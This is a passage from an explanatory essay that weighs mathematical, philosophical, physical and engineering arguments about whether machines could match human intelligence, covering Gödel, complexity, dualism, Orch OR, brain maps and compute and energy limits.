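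Penrose believes that conscious thinking has a non-computational ingredient, so he would presumably expect machines to fall short in other fields too. Gödel's theorem doesn't support that broader claim. It concerns special statements constructed for each machine, and a machine could fail to prove those while still proving more theorems than all living mathematicians.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable, but his theorem does not establish which.

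### A theorem about machines that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, used the same mathematics to prove something more limited. They show that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
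- A group of people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest case of the proof uses an AI system, A, that judges whether programs always finish or may run forever. Suppose a program runs A on its own code, then loops forever if A outputs "always finishes" and stops at once if A outputs anything else. If A is accurate, it can't output "always finishes", because the program would then run forever. So A outputs something else, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can therefore prove that the program always finishes, but A can't correctly report this.

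Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Even if A always halts and only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, it must still abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time. Retraining A to handle that program creates a new system, for which someone can write another program of the same kind.

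None of this prevents machines from surpassing people. Human-level reasoning in this sense means matching every provable human solution, which is far more than human-level AI requires. The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that is occasionally wrong, as people are. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their result concerns the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system.

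The human in the proof succeeds because she is separate from A and assumes that A is accurate. A second machine given the same assumption could write the same proof, so she needs no special mental power. If the assumption is false, her proof fails. The theorem therefore means that nobody can have a machine that they rightly assume is never wrong and that also solves every problem they can.

### Complex systems and the missing model

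In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that people could never create a program with general intelligence. They say that computers carry out algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, in their view, is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. If nobody can construct an adequate model, no amount of computation will reproduce the system's behaviour. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends this argument against critics.

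The formal part of the argument relies on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. In an idealised bottle of still water, for example, a single molecule eventually spends time in every part of the bottle, just as the molecules together fill every part of it. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, so what happens in one case depends on its particular past.

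Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who has written on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses. A win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,150, while the typical player has about 52p. A few very lucky players account for the difference.

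Machine learning, they argue, depends on a kind of regularity that such processes lack. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on past examples. It is guaranteed to do equally well on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. Because human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, future cases never come from the same distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

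The lack of a guarantee that a model will work does not make modelling impossible. Someone who moves to a foreign city has no guarantee that her habits will work there, but she usually copes. The gamble doesn't show that modelling is impossible either, because it is non-ergodic and yet very easy to model, as the arithmetic above shows. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, but then non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes those systems impossible to model. The argument has to rest on other features, such as shifting contexts and the lack of any fixed set of possible states. These make modelling hard, but the paper does not prove that they make it impossible to model such systems well enough for intelligent behaviour.

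The argument also comes close to ruling out human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They are strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is a physical system with this ability. It got the ability from evolution and a lifetime of experience, both limited samples of the past. They could reply that brains do not work by running mathematical models, and they may be right. But it would not follow that no computer could ever achieve the same ability in some other way, which their conclusion requires.

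### Simulating the brain from physics

A natural reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer could simulate the brain directly, from the laws of physics. This reply relies on the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed that a simple computing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 David Deutsch extended the claim from procedures to physical systems, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had to introduce a quantum computer to make this version work. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can in principle simulate a brain.

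Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, they correctly say that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Second, they say a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state, which for a brain means measuring roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and nobody can do this. Third, they say even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

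The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular person atom by atom. It is a much weaker objection to Chalmers's emulation argument, which needs only roughly the right behaviour. For that argument, a machine that behaved like some possible person would do as well as a copy of a real one. How much detail an emulation needs depends on facts about neurons and is still an open question.

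The last answer concedes too much, because a living person is also one path of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either. A simulation with the same limits would be human-level AI.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can get the equations and starting state the simulation needs, though they do not deny that a computer could run it if someone supplied both. So their claim is about what people can develop, and if it is true, Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is false.

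### Whether a machine has to model a brain

A machine also may not need a model of the brain to outperform one. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain. The argument from complexity would at most show that machines can't reproduce *all* human behaviour, including the moods, slips and private associations that come from having a particular body and history. A machine without these could still be better than humans at medicine or engineering.

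Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the world in which the machine has to act is also complex. They count all of inanimate nature as complex, including the weather. But meteorologists' partial models of the atmosphere still give useful forecasts. People don't have a complete model of the world either, so a machine can overtake them by being wrong less often.

In the rest of the paper, Landgrebe and Smith dispute the evidence that AI systems already have general abilities, mainly by pointing to faulty tests and to test questions that leaked into training data. They say that flawed benchmarks don't support their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because a bad test shows only that the test can't establish that the ability is there. They accept that AI systems still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to resist leaks. They also predict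 that systems will fail on constantly renewed tests made of material unlike anything in their training. An experiment could refute that prediction, but not their claim of impossibility.

### Whether learning to be human would take too long

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that nobody could produce human-like behaviour by training on data, because the computation would take too long. They claim that finding such a program is *intractable*, not that the program is impossible in principle. Intractable means roughly that the number of steps grows explosively with the size of the problem. If each extra item of information doubles the work, for example, a problem with 300 items takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster computers make almost no difference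 to growth of that kind.

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and can draw on examples of what people do in various situations. She has to find a program of limited size that matches human behaviour noticeably more often than guessing would. They show that a fast method for doing this would also give a fast method for problems that computer scientists believe have none. Nobody has proved that belief, but nearly everyone in the field shares it, so the weak step in the argument is elsewhere.

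The weak step is the description of the data. Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples could follow any pattern at all, including patterns built to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behaviour is not an arbitrary pattern, and a type of problem can be intractable in general while many cases of it are easy. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of every very large number, but anyone can find a factor of a number that ends in zero.

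Guerzhoy saw two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour itself is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for the built-in bias that every real learning system has towards some patterns over others, because that bias may happen to suit the data.

A child also has to learn from a limited number of examples to behave roughly as people do, and no child would manage it if the task were intractable for every learner. Children presumably succeed because human behaviour is full of regularities and their brains start out suited to finding them, two things the proof leaves out. The theorem also doesn't establish how long engineers would need to build such a learner, because that depends on their particular methods and data, and the theorem concerns the hardest possible data. It therefore doesn't support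 the objection that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce such brains and engineers don't have that long, though they may not.

Unlike the theorem about trusted machines, this one would limit performance if its assumption held, because it rules out even a rough match to human behavior. But the limit applies only to imitating people. A program that learns chess by playing against itself doesn't have to predict what a human would do, and it can check its progress by counting its wins. Similarly, an engineer who wants a machine to find proofs or design better batteries can reward it for results without solving the problem that van Rooij and her colleagues describe.

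## Whether the mind depends on something non-physical

An objection much older than the mathematical ones is that thinking depends on something non-physical as well as on the brain. Many religions call this the soul, and the objection is that engineers can't put one into a machine.

*Physicalism* is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical processes. *Dualism* is the view that some aspects of the mind are not physical. *Interactionist* dualism adds that these aspects affect what the body does. They can stop machines from matching people only if this form of dualism is true.

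### What would have to be true

Suppose that when a mathematician finds a proof, part of her reasoning happens in something non-physical that acts on her brain. A perfect copy of her brain would lack that part and might never find the proof. If people also couldn't create the missing part or reproduce what it does in another way, machines could keep improving forever without matching her.

The objection fails if either half of this is false. Suppose consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on behaviour. The nineteenth-century biologist T. H. Huxley compared it to the whistle of a steam engine, which does not help drive the wheels. Her brain alone would then find the proof, and a machine that copied her brain would write the same proof, whether or not it felt anything. About a third of the philosophers in a 2020 survey rejected or leaned against physicalism, but a philosopher can reject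 physicalism and still think the brain alone controls the body.

Now suppose the soul does affect behaviour, but a machine could have one. Turing raised this possibility in 1950 in answer to what he called the theological objection, that thinking is a function of an immortal soul which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected all of it but replied in theological terms. He thought the objection restricted God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant. He expected God to do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul, and he said the same of machines. In his view, building thinking machines would be no more irreverent than having children, and would provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

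The comparison with parents has force because, if interactionist dualism is true, parents regularly produce beings with souls by producing the right kind of body, without knowing how they do it. A dualist therefore needs a reason why souls come with cells but would not come with circuits. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) defends the theological objection and thinks Turing dismissed it too quickly, but defending the soul does not show that machines can't have one.

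### Causal closure and the replies to it

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked the philosopher René Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body. The modern version of her question relies on the *causal closure* of physics, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The mathematician's hand moves because her muscles contract, they contract because nerve impulses reach them, and those impulses have earlier physical causes. If this chain is complete, it leaves no role for the soul. A dualist could say that the movement has two sufficient causes, one physical and one not, but then the brain would have moved the hand without the soul.

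So an interactionist has to say that the chain of physical causes has a gap. For a soul to move a hand, channels in the membranes of nerve fibres, or something else in the brain, would have to behave differently from how the surrounding voltages and chemicals would make them behave. The inside of a resting nerve fibre is about 0.07 volts negative compared with the outside. When that difference shrinks far enough, the channels open and sodium ions rush in, which shrinks the difference further and opens more channels. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculates that about a million ions enter a typical fibre each time it fires. Neuroscientists have recorded from single channels since the 1970s and have not needed a non-physical cause to explain what they found.

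Dualists reply that closure is a generalisation from experience, mostly of isolated cells and simple systems. Nobody has traced every cause in the brain of a person proving a theorem, so they argue that assuming closure holds there amounts to assuming dualism is false. This point is fair but limited, because nobody has traced every cause in a working liver either, and few people think livers have a non-physical part.

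Critics of dualism also argue that a soul would have to add energy to the brain, which would violate the law of conservation of energy. Dualists answer that the law applies only to systems that nothing outside acts on, so it can't rule out a soul acting on the brain. Their logic is right, but their view then seems to predict small, unexplained changes of energy in the brain, which nobody has found.

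The most interesting reply is that a mind might influence what happens next because, according to standard quantum physics, a system's physical state often fixes only the probability of each outcome. The physicist Henry Stapp developed a theory of this kind in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same name. He designed it so that a person's thoughts could influence her brain even though the brain's surroundings constantly disturb it.

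If thoughts push the outcomes of quantum events towards intelligent behaviour, they should leave a pattern that quantum probabilities don't predict and that experimenters could in principle detect. If they leave no such pattern, the outcomes are indistinguishable from chance, and a machine with a source of random numbers could do equally well.

Although Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, he sees little evidence for the strong form that this objection requires, and thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not reproduce its role. But he does not regard the matter as entirely settled, because people know so little about the brain and consciousness. That seems about right, so the possibility of interactionist dualism should only slightly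 lower confidence that machines can match people.

### Machines that do not understand

Critics of AI often say that machines only imitate thought, which can sound like a claim that the mind depends on something non-physical. The best-known version of this criticism is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in Chinese symbols, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he does not understand a word. A computer following the same rules would do nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

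A common answer is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, although the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but Searle himself assumed that the answers would be as good as a native speaker's. If the rulebook gave better medical advice than any doctor, patients would recover just as well whether or not anyone in the room understood medicine.

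Searle rejected dualism and thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, a view he named *biological naturalism*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of it in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness depends on being a living thing, which has to regulate its body and keep itself alive. He also doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as we can separate a program from the computer that runs it. A simulated brain might not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories.

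He may well be right, but he also warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness go together. If intelligence can exist without consciousness, a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task without being conscious.

These arguments would limit performance only if some tasks required understanding or consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an "easy contrivance" if it kept giving good answers. If a lack of understanding did make the answers worse, people could detect this by testing the machine, without first deciding what understanding is.

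The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield made a related objection to Chalmers, that AI would process information without understanding it. Chalmers answered that one can define intelligence as understanding and make the same argument.

### The quantum theory of Penrose and Hameroff

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem led him to look for a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process takes place in *microtubules*, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape.

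Their theory, *orchestrated objective reduction* (Orch OR), starts from a puzzle in quantum physics. A particle can be in a *superposition* of two states, such as being in two places, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one. Physicists disagree about whether the superposition really ends, or *collapses*, and if so why. Penrose thinks that gravity causes the collapse after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is a constant and E is an energy that depends on how differently the two states distribute their mass. Superpositions that involve more mass collapse sooner. According to Orch OR, moments of consciousness occur when superpositions collapse in microtubules, and these collapses also influence how neurons fire.

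Penrose and Hameroff first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. McQueen (2023) explains in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* that this requires about 20 billion tubulins in about 20,000 neurons to share one superposition.

The superposition also has to survive until it collapses in the right way. When a water molecule or an ion bumps into something in a superposition of two places, the molecule or ion carries away information about where that thing is, and the quantum effects disappear. This is called *decoherence*, and it is why quantum computers are usually kept extremely cold. Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. He compared these times with brain processes that take between a thousandth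 and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule figure is at least ten billion times too short.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody held. He had assumed that the two superposed positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In Orch OR the distance is about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller, so decoherence takes correspondingly longer. After further corrections they calculated a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short for Orch OR. They reached 0.01 to 0.1 seconds only by assuming that ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules. *Quantum Models of Mind* found a mistake in the three researchers' treatment of temperature.

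Ma and Wang (2026), a review in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describes experiments in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. By then, supporters of Orch OR had proposed much faster collapses, one every 10⁻⁷ seconds.

| Case | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing, calculated | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Microtubule, calculated by a critic | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, recalculated by supporters | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
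| The same, with extra shielding assumed | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Microtubules in the laboratory, measured | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Needed by the original theory | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Needed by a later version | 10⁻⁷ |

The measured figure describes something much smaller than the later version needs, although the two values look close. The experimenters followed energy from absorbed light as it moved about 6.6 nanometres, which is less than the length of one tubulin unit. The later version needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins to act together, roughly one in ten thousand of all those in the brain. Shortening the time further gives only limited help, because by Penrose's formula a collapse ten times faster needs ten times as many tubulins. A collapse in a trillionth of a second would need more tubulins than Ma and Wang estimate the whole brain contains.

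### The test under the mountain

In the 1980s the physicist Lajos Diósi worked out a detailed model of collapse with the same formula for t as Penrose's. In his model, collapsing particles jiggle slightly, and charged particles that jiggle give off radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia, Curceanu and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for that radiation beneath 1,400 metres of rock in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory. They monitored a small germanium cylinder for two months and found no radiation beyond what they expected from leftover radioactivity in the apparatus. Diósi's model predicts less radiation if the collapse resolves a particle's mass less finely, so their result set a minimum for the length scale of that resolution. The minimum was about ten times the value that the simplest version of the model predicts.

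A year later, Curceanu, Diósi and others worked out what this meant for Orch OR. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports that if the separation is the size of a nucleus, a collapse within 25 milliseconds would require about 10²³ tubulins, a thousand times as many as the brain has. If the separation is about the size of a tubulin, 10¹² would be enough, but that would mean keeping a far larger mass in superposition than any laboratory has managed.

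The theory's supporters answered Tegmark by making the separation tiny, but Diósi's model then requires more tubulin than there is. A larger separation would weaken their answer to Tegmark.

They can avoid this problem by rejecting Diósi's model, as Penrose does. He thinks that collapse is instantaneous and produces no such radiation, so McQueen concludes that the experiment refuted a variant nobody had advocated and did not refute Penrose's version. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) also treats Penrose's version as still open. But McQueen notes that this version is hard to test because it lacks exact mathematical details. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (October 2026) continues the discussion of what the experiment excludes.

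### Rats under anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics may work by disturbing them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules should make an animal harder to put under. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave such a drug to eight male rats and timed how long each breathed an anaesthetic gas before it could no longer turn itself over when placed on its back. The timers did not know which injections contained the drug. Seven of the eight rats took longer after the drug than before it, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds.

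That is a large effect, but every rat had its drugged sessions after its undrugged ones, so the rats may have developed a tolerance to the gas. Four rats that did not get the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, although over a longer period. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance of that size could explain nearly all of the delay.

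Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice, using different drugs, broadly replicated the result. They still call for larger studies by independent laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance. Other experimenters have found that two anaesthetics shorten the distance light energy travels along microtubules, from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with one and 5.8 with the other, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*.

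Even if all these effects are real, they don't show that the brain uses quantum physics to think. Microtubules also carry materials inside neurons, so a drug that affects them could change neurons' signalling by ordinary means. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may fit non-quantum theories of consciousness.

A competing proposal by the physicist Matthew Fisher has done worse in one test. He suggested that the brain stores quantum information in the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei, and that a magnetic form of calcium might therefore affect consciousness differently from the common form. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which lowering calcium in the brains of mice deepened anaesthesia. Injecting either form of calcium reversed the effect, with no significant difference between the two.

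### A quantum brain would still be a physical one

If Penrose and Hameroff are right, the brain depends on new physics that no computer can simulate. That would undermine hopes of matching the brain with ordinary computers, and perhaps with quantum computers too, because an ordinary computer can in principle simulate a quantum computer, though often very slowly.

Even if human intelligence depends on new physics, Chalmers points out that there is no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same natural processes in an artificial system. Biochemists already assemble microtubules in test tubes, and the machine might have to contain something like them, or even living tissue. This requirement could delay human-level AI by a long time, but it would not make it impossible. Computers could also surpass people without these processes, unless they are essential to the tasks people care about.

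### Maps of brains

While researchers tested these theories, neuroscientists were finding out how much of the brain they could explain as a machine. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a computer model from that map. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of contact points in the map, and the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed further predictions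 by activating neurons in living flies with light.

Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The map did not include everything about how individual neurons behave, so they filled in the missing values by training the model to detect motion. The model's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Both models leave out a great deal, such as the shapes of the neurons and the slow effects of hormones. They work anyway, which is evidence that wiring and simple rules explain much of what these circuits do. This doesn't mean that anyone can yet emulate a whole fly. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and no one has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

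The MICrONS consortium (2025) mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare the cells' wiring with their activity. A human brain is more than a million times larger than this sample, so testing the emulation argument on one is still a long way off.

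None of this would have troubled Descartes, who thought that animals were machines and that only people had rational souls. The effects of alcohol, anaesthetics and brain injuries on human thought don't refute him either, since an interactionist expects a soul to work badly through an impaired brain. To refute interactionism directly, researchers would have to explain human reasoning in physical terms, which they are far from doing.

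### What would support the non-physical view

The clearest evidence that the mind depends on something non-physical would be neurons that depart from what physics predicts. Suppose researchers could measure every known physical influence on a group of neurons in a person solving a problem, and predict how likely each neuron was to fire. If the neurons kept departing from those predictions in ways that helped solve the problem, and independent laboratories replicated the result, physicalism would face a serious challenge. Physicalists would first suspect an unknown physical influence, and dualists would have to rule that out.

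A failed brain emulation could provide weaker evidence. If engineers copied a human brain and every part behaved correctly when tested alone, but the whole could not reason, the copy would be missing something. That might be a soul, but it might also be a chemical signal that nobody had thought to include. The failures of today's AI systems can't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody built those systems as copies of brains.

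The success of today's chatbots counts against one version of dualism. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes predicted that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He took this ability as a sign of a rational soul. Today's chatbots have it, so a dualist who claims that machines will never match people must name another ability that depends on the soul.

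## What physics and engineering allow

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a small light bulb. If the mind is wholly physical, the laws of physics allow matter to produce human-level intelligence on that much power. Silicon chips might still have tighter limits than brains, and engineers might run out of electricity, chips, training data or money before they built a machine that matched human intelligence.

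### What 20 watts can pay for

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) gives off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the basic laws of physics never destroy information. When a computer erases a bit, the information therefore goes either into another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

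At body temperature (310 kelvin), the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts erasing bits at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Estimates of the computing needed to match a brain are much lower. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. He assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, that 0.1 to 1 signals cross each synapse per second, and that each crossing requires 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

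He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. Neuroscientists don't agree on this. For example, neurons may fire more often than he assumes, or do complicated computation inside a single cell.

At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could erase 70,000 times as many bits a second as there are FLOP a second at the top of Carlsmith's range. That ratio overstates how much more computation the limit allows, because a FLOP is a much bigger unit than a bit erasure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even an operation on very short, 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. If each switch erased one bit, 20 watts at the Landauer limit would allow between 2 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second.

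Some logical steps, such as turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, are reversible. They erase no information, so they have no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any computation with reversible steps alone. Carlsmith's figures describe what a digital computer would need to match a brain's performance, which may differ from what happens inside the brain. A chemical process that uses almost no energy in a neuron might take a great many FLOP to simulate. He therefore treats the Landauer limit as a rough guide to the most computing anyone would need, not as a strict upper bound.

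Counting parts can also make a system look far more powerful than it is. Carlsmith applies the method to Nvidia's V100 chip. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴.

### What it would cost to run a machine like that

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and draws 700 watts. Ho and colleagues put its August 2023 price at $30,000 and the price of US industrial electricity at about 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Based on these figures, and assuming every chip runs at full speed, a machine that matched a brain would cost the following.

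| FLOP a second needed | H100 chips | Price of the chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | $300 | 7 watts | less than a tenth of a cent |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $30,000 | 700 watts | 7 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $3 million | 70 kilowatts | $7 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $30 billion | 700 megawatts | $70,000 |

Across Carlsmith's main range, the electricity to run a human-level machine costs less than most people's wages. The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a worse case, in which each machine needs 10,000 high-end chips and uses about $700 of electricity an hour. At that price, human-level machines would exist but would replace very few workers.

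The table leaves out memory, which may matter more. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network on the scale of the brain but lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to work out the network's anatomy again at every step. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 125,000 of them, even if one chip were fast enough to do the calculations. Slower memory is far cheaper, but then the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

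The table also assumes that somebody has the right program, and training one takes far more computing than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training an image-recognition system took about a billion times as much computing as using it to classify one picture.

The brain also suggests how much computing learning requires. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so if her brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it has done about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Ten thousand H100s could do that in 28 hours, or in about four months if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A learning method as efficient as hers would therefore need no more computing than large companies already have. However, she started with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to find an equally good starting point.

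### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked how fast a computer could be if physics were the only constraint. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit rises with the system's energy. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if it used all the energy in its mass, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases.

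He warns that computers may never get near this figure, because almost all of an ordinary computer's energy is locked up in its mass. But a machine that fell short of it by a factor of a billion billion billion would still have far more computing power than any of Carlsmith's estimates for the brain.

### A million times faster

Harris claims that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do 20,000 years of thinking in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years. For single components, a factor of a million is even a little low. A transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second and a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the transistor is about ten million times faster.

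A mind made of fast components isn't necessarily fast, because the components have to exchange information. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 chip. If distant parts of a brain exchange signals in a hundredth of a second, a machine that thought in the same way a million times faster would have to do so in ten billionths of a second. Light travels three metres in that time, so the whole machine would have to fit in a room. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, it would also need 10²¹ FLOP a second, or a million H100s drawing 700 megawatts. Nobody could fit that many chips into a room or keep them cool.

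Memory slows today's systems much more than the speed of light does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's stored numbers from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion of these numbers and each takes one byte. An H100 chip can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so one pass takes about 21 thousandths of a second. The calculations themselves take less than a hundredth of that time. The model would produce just under 50 tokens a second, perhaps 15 times the speed of human speech.

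Engineers get around this by answering many users at once, so that one pass through memory serves all of them. That increases total output but does not make any single answer faster. In his lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) made the related point that doing many things in parallel hides the delay in reaching memory but doesn't remove the limit on how much data can flow.

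So Harris's figure makes more sense as an amount of work than as a speed. A million copies of a human-level machine, each thinking at human speed, would also do 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and they wouldn't have to fit in one room. Lloyd's limit is also on total operations, which stay the same if a computer's energy is spread over many slow parts instead of a few fast ones. But copies help only with work that can be divided up, unlike a long proof in which each step depends on the one before.

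Kelly's point about waiting for experiments matters even when a research programme needs few of them. If waiting takes up 1 per cent of the programme's time, infinitely fast thought would make it only 100 times faster. Harris's 20,000 years of work would then take 200 years instead of a week.

### How much better chips can get

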